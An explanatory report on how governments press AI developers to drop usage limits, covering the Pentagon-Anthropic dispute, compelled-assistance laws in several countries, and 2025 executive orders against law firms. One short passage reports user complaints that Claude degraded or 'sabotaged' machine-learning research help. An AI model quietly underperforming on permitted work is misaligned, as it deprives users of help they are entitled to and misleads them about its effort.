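# How governments press AI companies to drop limits on the use of their models

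## What a use restriction is and how a government can act against one

A use restriction is a limit that a developer of large AI models places on what customers may do with them. Developers set these limits through usage policies, contracts and technical safeguards, and they commonly rule out weapons design and covert surveillance. Armies, intelligence services and police forces want to do some of the things that developers rule out, and their own countries' laws may well permit them. A restriction can therefore bring a developer into conflict with a government that is its customer, its regulator or both.

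The best-documented conflict of this sort began in the United States in late 2025, between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War). Anthropic refused to drop restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. It made two such designations, each under a different statute. A district court set aside one in August. An appeals court upheld the other in September, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The litigation produced an unusually detailed public account of how such restrictions work.

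### Where a restriction sits

A developer can build a restriction into the model, run it in software around the model, or write it into the contract.

Restrictions in the model come from training. Developers have people rate a model's answers and train it towards the ones they rate highly, or they train it against a written set of principles, a method Anthropic calls Constitutional AI. Either way, the finished model tends to refuse some requests. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) argues that nobody can simply remove such limits, because doing so leaves "a fundamentally different system" that behaves unpredictably where the stakes are high. That is probably too strong as a general rule, since developers do retrain models for particular customers. Anthropic fine-tuned a version of Claude Sonnet to suit classified work, according to the sworn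 statement summarised in *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*. Still, only someone who can retrain the model can remove a restriction of this type.

Software around the model, by contrast, checks requests and answers while the model is running, and can flag or block them. The developer can loosen it for one customer and leave it in place for the rest. Anthropic offers this under its *Usage Policy* to vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A user may not be able to tell which kind of limit is at work. In November 2026, some users complained that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning research. An Anthropic spokesman replied that the company did not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time" but had limited some AI research skills in training (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*).

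A restriction in a contract is only a promise by the customer. To enforce it, the developer has to find out about a breach and then cut the customer off or go to court.

Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were of this last type. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version of Claude has all three kinds of protection. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has instead used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner platforms. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The Pentagon's usage policy was also looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive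 cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but kept the two bans that were later disputed. Lin found the policy to be "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of what the Pentagon did with the model.

After Anthropic delivers a Claude model to the Pentagon, the model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before the Pentagon lets it replace the old one. A civilian agency did run into a technical restriction in 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial model, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem.

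These facts come mostly from declarations by Anthropic's own staff, but the government offered no evidence against them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who was also negotiating the contract, had given a different account in a memorandum of March 2, 2026, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. By the summer, the government's lawyers had dropped that claim for a narrower one, that Anthropic could alter a future model before handing it over.

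The appeals court for the D.C. Circuit gave this narrower worry much more weight than Lin did. Before hearing argument, it asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" delivery, according to Jones Walker, the law firm where Lee and colleagues work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports the court's answer that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." The two courts largely agree that Anthropic could not control the model in use but would have trained the next one. They disagree about whether the Pentagon's own testing, and its control over when a new version is installed, are enough protection.

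### Five kinds of lever

A government that wants an AI company to drop a use restriction can decline to buy from it, punish it, compel it to comply, withhold a permission it needs, or ask in a way that implies a threat.

The simplest way for a government to act against a use restriction is to decline to buy the model. The agency that needs the model can make this decision itself. For a new contract it can decide in a day, but removing a product already in its systems takes longer (the Pentagon allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude). The restriction stays in place unless the loss of business persuades the company to drop it, which depends on how much the company needs the sale and whether a rival will sell without the limit. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, pointed to such rivals in February 2026 when he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such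 concerns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch away from Claude.

Punishment extends beyond the government's own purchases. An agency can bar a company from future contracts, or a minister can tell other firms to stop dealing with it. In the United States, a contractor facing ordinary suspension or debarment gets notice and a chance to respond. The supply-chain statutes let a department head act much faster, and Hegseth signed the Anthropic determination one week after first threatening it. A Yale Journal on Regulation blog contrasted this with winding the relationship down "through ordinary procurement channels." Punishment also removes the supplier without removing the restriction. It affects restrictions through fear, both in the punished company and in others. As Lin wrote, a public example "by definition, operates by deterring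 third-party behavior."

A government that uses compulsion targets the restriction itself and keeps the supplier. The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders first and direct the supply of goods and services. In several countries, a court, minister or agency can also issue a technical assistance order, which requires a company to help the state gain access to data or systems. An order can bind a company from the day an official signs it, but the company may well challenge an unusual one. Lee and colleagues point out that the Defense Production Act's power to allocate supplies has gone largely untested since the Korean War.

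The effect of this lever depends heavily on whether the restriction is in the contract or in the model's training. To override a contractual ban, the government must order the company to sell the model without that clause, whereas overriding a trained restriction requires making engineers build a different product. Lee and colleagues treat the threat against Anthropic as an attempt to force it to redesign a safety architecture. According to Lin's findings, the two disputed limits on Claude Gov were contract terms, so an order could have set them aside without changing the model, unless the model's training also led it to refuse some of the tasks.

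Withholding a permission works more slowly. A company may need a regulator to clear a merger, a ministry to license an export, or an agency to approve a product, and the body named in the relevant statute decides. Reviews take months, and the delay itself can cost the company enough to put pressure on it. Refusal alone doesn't change the restriction or the company's status as a supplier. It works only if the company concludes that it must give up the restriction to get approval. An official who wants the company to draw that conclusion has good reason not to put it in writing, since the statute seldom makes a usage policy grounds for refusing a merger or a licence.

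Officials can also make a request with an implied threat, which American lawyers call jawboning. This requires no statute, and any official can do it with a phone call or a social media post. If the company gives in, the government gets the use it wanted and keeps the supplier, and there may be no order to appeal. But the law limits how far officials can go. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court let the gun-rights group pursue a claim that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to cut ties with it because of its advocacy. Lin relied on that case in reasoning that a government cannot escape the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by targeting a speaker's business relationships.

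Officials often use several kinds of pressure together. At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth reminded Anthropic of its competitors, threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk if it did not accept "all lawful uses" within three days, and raised the Defense Production Act as the alternative.

### Customer and regulator

The law treats these methods differently depending on whether the government is acting as a customer or as a regulator. As a customer, it may broadly choose whom it deals with, as the Supreme Court recognised in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940). Nobody in the Anthropic litigation disputed that the Pentagon could pick another AI vendor, and Judge Lin's preliminary injunction of March 2026 did not require it to use Claude. As a regulator, the government needs a statute authorising what it does and must follow the procedure in that statute, and constitutional limits apply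 in full.

American law also limits what the government can do as a customer. Courts have held since 1996 that a contractor can challenge the loss of a government contract on the grounds that it was punishment for the contractor's speech. They judge such claims by a balancing test first developed for public employees, which gives the government's interest in running its operations well more weight than it would have against an ordinary citizen.

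The capacity in which the government acted therefore matters a great deal, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the Pentagon's measures as those of a regulator. President Trump had ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth had announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised this. The agencies that had cut Anthropic off said they were "merely engaged in internal IT housekeeping", but Judge Lin rejected that argument for those whose orders were final.

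The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower measure under a different statute, and its majority viewed that measure as closer to a customer's decision. The majority thought the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because it advocated AI regulation.

The government has a serious argument about who should decide how the military uses a model. Lee and colleagues, who are critical of the Pentagon overall, grant that accountability for military conduct runs through Congress, the courts and the chain of command, not through a software vendor's terms of service. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, an advocacy group's statement against Lin's decision, warns that armed forces that depend on a model face "operational uncertainty" if its maker reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon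 makes the military decisions, but said it was describing what its product could safely do and declining to sell it for other uses.

If a restriction is no more than that, a government that dislikes it can switch to another supplier. Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, took roughly this view. He accepted that the government could refuse to contract with Anthropic, and could even insist on removing Claude from its supply chain, but he objected to it then trying to destroy the company. Switching works less well where no other supplier is as good, or where every supplier imposes the same limit.

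### The position in 2024

At the start of 2024, the four best-known American developers all had some restriction that affected military work, but the restrictions varied widely. OpenAI's was the plainest until January 10, when the company removed a ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policy, as The Intercept (2024) revealed. The new text still banned developing weapons. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*, OpenAI's spokesman told The Intercept that the company wanted a set of universal principles that people could remember and apply, but would not say whether the remaining ban on harming others excluded military use in general. In a statement that Army Technology quoted, OpenAI said it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the old wording had left it unclear whether such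 work was allowed.

In June 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions to the company's general policy for selected government agencies. The exceptions covered legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or warning of possible military action. Google's limits were in the AI principles it adopted in 2018, and Meta's were in the acceptable use policy for its Llama models.

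| Developer | What it forbade to military customers in 2024 | What it forbade to police customers in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All "military and warfare" use until January 10; after that, developing or using weapons | Automated high-stakes decisions in law enforcement; facial recognition |
| Anthropic | Weapons design or use, disinformation and malicious cyber operations; intelligence analysis allowed to selected agencies from June | Predictive policing, facial recognition, tracking people without consent, decisions on parole or sentencing |
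| Google | Weapons, and surveillance that violates international norms; other military work allowed | No separate police rule; the surveillance limit applied |
| Meta | Military, warfare and espionage uses of Llama, until an exception for US national security agencies in November | No separate police rule; general bans on unlawful use applied |

The entries in the table differ in kind as well as in scope. Google's principles were a public statement about what Google itself would build, so a customer could not break them as it could a contract. Meta let anyone download Llama and run it on their own machines, so its ban depended on the licence alone, much as Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Gov later depended on the contract. By 2025 American law enforcement agencies were complaining that Anthropic's surveillance limits got in their way, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One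 Good AI Company in Trump's America*. All four developers had written their own limits and could change them at any time, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each did before the end of the year.

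## Laws that compel companies to give technical help, 2016 to 2026

Before 2025, governments that wanted help from an unwilling technology company mostly used surveillance and criminal-procedure laws, usually to get someone's data from a phone maker, telecoms operator or email provider. Five of these laws are most relevant to AI developers: the All Writs Act and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in the United States, Australia's 2018 assistance law, the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. All five predate ChatGPT, although in 2024 the US Congress amended Section 702 and the UK Parliament amended the Investigatory Powers Act.

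### The All Writs Act and the San Bernardino iPhone

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions", so a judge who has granted a search warrant can order someone else to help carry it out. The Act does not specify who can be ordered to help or what help the judge can demand. The Supreme Court set a test in *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), when it upheld an order making a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavily the order burdened it, and whether the investigators could manage without its help.

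In February 2016 Sheri Pym, a magistrate judge in California, used the Act to order Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. It was the work phone of one of the two attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The FBI could not safely guess the passcode because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong tries. Pym ordered Apple to write software for that one phone that would switch off the erase function, remove the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses by computer.

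The Justice Department argued that the request was modest. It said that the county government, which owned the phone, had consented to the search, that Apple could keep the software on its premises, and that only Apple could make the phone accept it. Apple answered that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks, that Congress had never given investigators this power, and that making engineers write code against the company's convictions was compelled speech. The day before the hearing, the government said an outside party had shown the FBI another possible way in. It dropped the case a week later, so the court never ruled on Apple's objections. James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in New York, had meanwhile refused a similar order in a drug case, partly because Congress had considered such a power and not enacted it. Neither magistrate's decision binds other courts.

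The Act has no secrecy rule, but judges can seal an order during an investigation. A company can ask the judge to withdraw the order and then appeal through the ordinary courts.

### Section 702 directives

Under Section 702, a judge approves a surveillance programme, but the intelligence agencies choose the individual targets. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) sets out the steps. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification describing how the agencies will pick targets and handle what they collect. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, can approve it for up to a year. The two officials can then direct any "electronic communication service provider" to help. A directive quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a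 database of court cases, required one company to "immediately provide the Government with all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection.

Targets must be foreigners outside the United States. The agencies may not target anyone they know to be in the country, but they do collect Americans' messages to and from foreign targets. The company has to protect the secrecy of the collection. The government pays it, and the statute shields it from lawsuits. The company can ask the surveillance court to modify or set aside a directive, and can appeal to a review court and then to the Supreme Court. A company that simply refuses risks contempt. When Yahoo fought a directive under a predecessor law in 2008, the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day.

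One company won a challenge to directives under FISA 702 in 2022. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2023) redacts the company's name. *FISC rules that redacted is not subject to FISA 702* (2023), a post on the national security blog emptywheel, says the company accepted directives for one of its services and contested them for another. The review court agreed that the definition of a provider applies service by service. Press reports in 2024 said the dispute concerned data centres for cloud computing.

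Congress reversed the result in April 2024 by adding to the list any service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications, with exceptions for dwellings, restaurants and some other premises (U.S. Code, *§ 1881. Definitions*). The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (Congressional Record, 2024) says the change is meant to cover only companies offering the service in that litigation, and calls their number "extremely small". The Justice Department promised Congress a classified list of those companies. Goitein (2026), who studies surveillance law at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, told Congress that the new wording covers a "dizzying range" of companies.

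Goitein's reading fits the wording better, though the committee has better evidence of how the government planned to use it. But the committee's statement is not law, and a later administration could apply the text as written. The Senate committee tried to write the limit into an intelligence bill in 2024, but the House committee's version left it out, according to The Record's *No FISA fix in annual intelligence policy bill approved by House panel*. A proposal to narrow the definition was still before Congress in 2026.

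Section 702 ended automatically on June 12, 2026, but directives already in force continue until they expire, as do the liability shield and the court's power to punish refusal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court had approved the latest certifications on March 17, so collection can continue until March 2027. After that, without a new law, the agencies would generally need an individual court order for each target. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing in November to renew the law before the new Congress sits. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill.

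### Australia's notices and China's general duty

Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 sets out the kinds of help in much more detail. It applies to any "designated communications provider", which includes anyone who runs an electronic service with at least one end user in Australia and anyone who develops software for such a service. Agencies have three instruments:

- A technical assistance request asks for voluntary help and protects the company from civil liability for giving it.
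- A technical assistance notice requires help the company is already able to give. The head of ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency, or of a police force can issue one.
- A technical capability notice requires the company to build a new ability to help. The attorney-general issues it, with the communications minister's approval.

The Act lists the kinds of help an agency can ask for, including removing electronic protection, handing over technical information, installing or using software, and changing the characteristics of a service. A compulsory notice must relate to serious crime or national security, and the official who issues it must find it reasonable, proportionate and technically feasible. An agency that would otherwise need a warrant to read someone's messages still needs one.

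A notice may not require a company to build a "systemic weakness" into its electronic protection, meaning a weakness that affects a whole class of technology. The ban covers any new decryption capability that would put other people's data at risk, but not a weakness introduced selectively for one target. Technology companies objected that this distinction is hard to maintain, since a tool built for one user's phone usually works on other phones of the same model.

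Someone who unlawfully reveals a notice faces up to five years in prison, although companies may publish how many notices they receive. A company facing a capability notice can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge. A court can review whether the decision to issue a notice was lawful, but there is no appeal on the merits. Published police figures for the first two years show voluntary requests and no compulsory notices.

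Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand that help. The law doesn't list the permitted demands or require them to be technically feasible. It forbids officials to exceed their powers and lets people report abuses, but it provides no court procedure for contesting a demand. People who obstruct intelligence work can be detained for up to 15 days.

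Lawyers for Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, argued in 2018 that these articles do not require a company to plant back doors in its products, because any help must comply with other laws. That is a fair reading of the text, but it would offer a company little protection in practice, since the agency making the demand also has the most say over what the law permits.

### The British notice to Apple

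Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act, the UK home secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice. The notice requires the company to keep or build the ability to respond to warrants, which can include the ability to remove encryption it has applied. It does not itself order the company to hand over data. Before giving a notice, the home secretary must consult the company, weigh the cost and feasibility, and consider the notice necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, must also approve it.

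The company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists. It can ask the home secretary to review the notice, and the home secretary must consult a technical board and a judicial commissioner. Since the 2024 amendments, the company may not make changes during the review that would reduce the access it already gives. It can also bring a claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases that sits partly in secret.

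The Washington Post reported in February 2025 that the Home Office had served such a notice on Apple the month before. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud data on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the data even when it receives a lawful demand. Later that month Apple withdrew the setting in Britain. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, judges that Apple in effect complied by withdrawing it. That seems right for British customers, because without the setting Apple holds the keys to most of their backups and can respond to warrants. But Apple avoided building a way into the encrypted system that people use elsewhere.

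Apple also went to the tribunal. The Home Office asked for even the existence of the claim to be kept secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal refused and named Apple and the subject of the case. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* describes a separate challenge, which the group brought in March 2025 with Liberty and two individuals.

The most effective pressure on the British government that year probably came from the US government. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review, and President Trump compared the demand to something you hear about China. In July 2025 a British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On August 19 Gabbard announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported that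 the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time for British users' data, and that the US administration had stopped pressing for withdrawal.

According to the judgment of Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), the three judges who now have the case, the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of a "change of circumstances", which the public judgment does not explain. Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. The Home Office still refused to confirm or deny that it had served any notice, and the judges heard argument on that refusal in September, partly in closed session. Shortly before the hearing, two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal, saying that the UK had let Apple brief the US vice president and attorney general about its case but had forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress.

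On November 19, 2026 the tribunal ruled against the Home Office and confirmed that the Home Office had given Apple a notice. Crane (2026) gives the reasons in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, a summary from a barristers' chambers with members on both sides. The judges inferred that the government had already departed from its own policy by authorising officials to brief the press and Apple to brief American officials. Anyone with even a passing interest in the subject also already knew about the notice.

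A government spokesperson then publicly defended the notice, saying it "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help the police. The spokesperson said decisions about public safety must be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies." American officials made much the same argument against Anthropic's limits on military use.

Whether the notice is lawful remains undecided. The parties had planned a hearing for December 2026 and now expect one in the first half of 2027. The notice's content is still secret. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that, as of November 21, Apple's support page indicated that users outside the UK could still turn the setting on.

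### How far the laws reach AI developers

A government might want an AI developer to hand over a particular user's chats, or it might want to run the model for a purpose that the developer's policy forbids. The laws that compel technical help are much better suited to the first demand.

| Law | Handing over a user's chats | Running the model for a forbidden purpose |
|---|---|---|
| All Writs Act | Seldom needed, because an ordinary warrant is enough | Weak basis; needs a court case to assist |
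| Section 702 | Probably covered if the user is a foreigner abroad | Covered only if it helps to collect communications |
| Australia's 2018 Act | Covered, with a warrant where one is required | Arguable for police and ASIO; the armed forces cannot issue a notice |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act | Probably covered, together with a warrant | Weak basis unless it helps to carry out a warrant |
| China's National Intelligence Law | Covered | Covered by the general wording |

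American police can already obtain chats with a search warrant under the Stored Communications Act, an older law on emails and other stored messages. Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre on internet law, argues that prompts and answers are the "contents of electronic communications" under the Act, and that an AI company is an electronic communication service, a remote computing service or both. The centre cites an affidavit that relied on the Act to support a federal warrant served on OpenAI. The affidavit shows how the government interprets the Act, but it is not a court ruling.

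Section 702 uses both of those categories, so if the argument is right, a directive could have applied to a chatbot company even before 2024. The remote computing category seems the easier fit, because it covers computer storage or processing offered to the public, and a chatbot company processes a customer's text to produce a reply. The communication category is less certain, because the user is writing to a program, not to another person. The wider definition of 2024 probably matters more for the data centres and cloud companies that host models. Since the courts apply the definition service by service, a developer's public chatbot could be covered while a model it supplies only to one agency is not.

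The British definition covers messages to a program because it counts signals "between a person and a thing" as communications. A chatbot company with British users therefore appears to be a telecommunications operator, although no court has said so. A notice might then stop the company from adopting a design that prevents it from reading its customers' chats, much as the notice to Apple concerned encryption that prevented Apple from reading its users' data. Australian law covers the provider of any electronic service with at least one user in Australia.

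The demand to run the model is harder to fit into these laws, because most of them exist to help the state learn something about a target. Suppose American police have lawfully seized a phone and want a model to identify the faces in its photographs, which the developer forbids. Under the 1977 test, a company's connection to the case matters. The phone company's lines had carried the suspect's calls, and Apple had made the iPhone and controlled its software. The AI developer would have no connection beyond owning a useful tool, and the police could probably buy another. If the limit existed only in a contract, the burden would be the developer's weakest objection, since nobody would have to write any code. If the model refused because of its training, the developer could repeat most of what Apple argued in 2016. A military operation would normally involve no warrant or court case for the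 writ to assist.

Section 702 has a similar gap, because it requires companies to help acquire communications but not to help analyse them afterwards with an AI model. The British power also depends on a warrant or authorisation that the company is helping to carry out.

Of the four democratic laws, Australia's comes closest to letting a government force an AI developer to drop a limit, because its list of acts includes using software and changing a service. The law's ban on systemic weaknesses would not obviously help the developer, because it covers electronic protection such as encryption, not a rule against facial recognition. The developer would have to argue that the notice was unreasonable or disproportionate, or that the help fell outside the list. China's law raises fewer textual obstacles because its duty to assist has no categories, so an AI company there could not argue that the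 law didn't cover the type of help requested.

Some demands would combine the two. An agency with a suitable warrant might want a developer to have its chatbot draw information out of a suspect, or to give that suspect an altered version. Developers commonly forbid covert surveillance, but in this case it would serve the kind of investigation these laws were written for. The British and Australian powers fit such an order quite well.

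As of early December 2026, no order under any of the five laws is publicly known to have made an AI developer run its model for a purpose the developer forbids. When the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic, it relied on the Defense Production Act instead. The lack of a known order is only weak evidence that none exists, because the list of companies covered by the 2024 change to Section 702 is classified, and an Australian or British developer under a notice could not lawfully announce it. The British demand became public within weeks, first through a leak and then because customers could see that they had lost a feature. But if an order set aside a purely contractual limit, like those on the Pentagon's version of Claude, nobody outside the deal would see any change in the product.

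## Executive orders against law firms and universities, 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration won concessions from nine large law firms and several universities without using any law that compels help. It named a target, cut off or threatened the money and access the target depended on, then offered to lift the penalty in return for new policies, free work or a payment. It also put pressure on the law firms' clients. Courts that struck down these penalties relied on some of the precedents that Judge Lin later applied in Anthropic's case.

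### The order against Perkins Coie

President Trump signed the order against Perkins Coie, a firm of about 1,200 lawyers, on March 6, 2025. The firm had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and opposed Trump's challenges to the 2020 election results. A month before the order, it had sued over his ban on transgender people serving in the military. Beryl Howell, the federal judge who heard the firm's challenge to the order, went through the order section by section in her *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

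It began with findings. Trump accused the firm of "dishonest and dangerous activity" and of racial discrimination, and concluded that it should have neither access to national secrets nor federal money. The firm had no chance to answer first. The other sections turned the findings into instructions:

- Agencies had to suspend the security clearances of everyone at the firm while they reviewed them. About 24 employees held one, including two who needed it as military reservists.
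- Agencies had to make federal contractors disclose any business with Perkins Coie, even if it had nothing to do with the federal contract. As far as the law allowed, they had to end contracts for which Perkins Coie had been doing any work.
- Agencies had to limit the firm's access to federal buildings and officials, and could not hire anyone from the firm without a waiver.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, had to review hiring at large law firms. It sent Perkins Coie an 11-page demand for information without the sworn charge that normally comes first.

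The contracting section was probably the most dangerous for Perkins Coie. The firm's fifteen largest clients, which brought in almost a quarter of its revenue, all held federal contracts or subcontracts. A client that wanted to keep its federal work had good reason to find other lawyers, whatever it thought of the order. On the day Trump signed it, a client of seven years dropped the firm from its cases before a federal agency. The next day, a government contractor that the firm had represented for 35 years hired other lawyers for two pending matters. Officials also turned the firm's lawyers away from meetings. All of this happened in less than a week, as Perkins Coie sued on March 11 and Howell temporarily blocked most of the order the next day.

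On March 14, Trump signed a nearly identical order against another firm, Paul Weiss. He revoked it seven days later in return for the firm's commitments to be politically neutral in choosing clients, to hire and promote on merit, and to do $40 million of free legal work during Trump's term.

### The firms that settled

Eight more firms, none of which had been the subject of an order, made deals by April 11. Skadden, Willkie Farr, Milbank and Cadwalader each pledged $100 million in free legal work. Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, A&O Shearman and Simpson Thacher each pledged $125 million. With Paul Weiss's share, the total is about $940 million, which matches the figure in *Big Law's Billion-Dollar Capitulation* (Wehle, 2026). Trump said of the firms that "they've given me a lot of money considering they've done nothing wrong."

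The terms of the deals were vague. Howell asked the government's lawyer whether anyone had written them down, how long they lasted and who would choose the recipients of the free work, and the lawyer could not say. More than a year later, Kirkland became the first firm to give Congress a detailed account. It had done about 6,491 hours of free work for federal agencies and an investment body tied to a trade deal with Japan, according to The Dispute Index's *Kirkland & Ellis free legal work for the Trump administration* (2026). The firm valued this work at $11.8 million, less than a tenth of its pledge. It had turned down requests to work on renaming the Kennedy Center, a Washington arts venue, and to represent a veterans' group that supported Trump's planned triumphal arch. Three Democratic lawmakers called the deal a corrupt bargain. Kirkland denied any quid pro quo and said it had kept the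 right to refuse work.

Settling may have cost firms less than the headline sums suggest. *paul weiss*, a collection of critical blog posts (Masnick, 2026), recounts the legal commentator David Lat's argument in mid-2026 that things had not turned out so badly for the firms that settled. But Lat had also found that large firms were mostly absent from the many lawsuits against the administration's policies. If the deals helped cause that absence, the government gained mainly from the cases that firms did not take, which nobody can quantify.

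The deals also left the firms exposed to further demands. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed all nine, along with the four firms that had sued, for their communications with Boris Epshteyn, Trump's personal lawyer, who had negotiated the agreements. The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, had been seeking the same material from the administration in a separate lawsuit. Some of the settling firms feared that resisting the subpoenas would bring a new executive order, according to a New York Times report that Masnick quotes.

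Howell suggested that some clients might doubt how vigorously a firm would represent them against the government once it had made such a deal, especially as the published terms only postponed the threat. Anthropic reportedly cut ties with two of the nine firms, Skadden and Latham & Watkins.

### The firms that sued

Four firms challenged their orders in the federal district court in Washington, and each won before a different judge.

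| Firm | Main grievance behind the order | Ruling for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Perkins Coie | Work for Hillary Clinton's campaign and in election cases | Beryl Howell, May 2, 2025 |
| Jenner & Block | Past employment of Andrew Weissmann, a prosecutor in the Russia investigation | John Bates, May 23, 2025 |
| WilmerHale | Ties to Robert Mueller, who led that investigation | Richard Leon, May 27, 2025 |
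| Susman Godfrey | Election-related litigation | Loren AliKhan, June 27, 2025 |

All four firms claimed retaliation, meaning that the government had punished them for speech the First Amendment protects. Howell explained that to win, a firm must show that it engaged in protected activity, that the government's response would deter a person of "ordinary firmness" from speaking again, and that the activity caused the response. Even then, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), the government can win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

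Perkins Coie's protected activity was easy to identify, because the Supreme Court treats a lawyer's advocacy in court as speech. Howell also counted the firm's public support for diversity. She cited the clients it had lost and the other firms that had settled as evidence of deterrence. She reasoned that if some of the country's richest law firms would pledge $100 million or more to avoid such an order, the order would certainly deter a person of ordinary firmness.

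On causation, the government said it was acting on concerns about national security and discrimination. Lawyers at Perkins Coie had hired Fusion GPS, the research company behind a dossier on Trump's alleged links to Russia, for the Clinton campaign, but none of them still worked at the firm. The order against Paul Weiss had also suspended clearances, and Trump lifted that order within a week in return for promises unrelated to protecting secrets. The evidence of discrimination was mainly the firm's statements about diversity and a fellowship that the government conceded was now open to everyone. The government therefore had little basis for saying that it would have issued the Perkins Coie order anyway.

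The government also argued that it was only a customer and employer deciding whom to deal with. It asked for the more lenient balancing test that courts have applied to contractors since *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Howell refused because Perkins Coie had no government contract, as the government itself had said when arguing that the firm lacked standing to challenge the contracting section. She added that the order would fail the balancing test too, since the government had shown no legitimate interest.

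The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Jenner & Block in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that describes the targets as firms that "did not bow to the current presidential administration's political orthodoxy." That description fits the deals, in which the administration dropped its objections to firms once they made political and financial concessions.

The government appealed all four rulings. On March 2, 2026, it told the appeals court that it would drop the cases, then changed its mind within 24 hours, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal* recounts. The court let it continue. In later filings, the Justice Department asked the judges to review each section of the orders separately, so that some could remain in force even if others were struck down.

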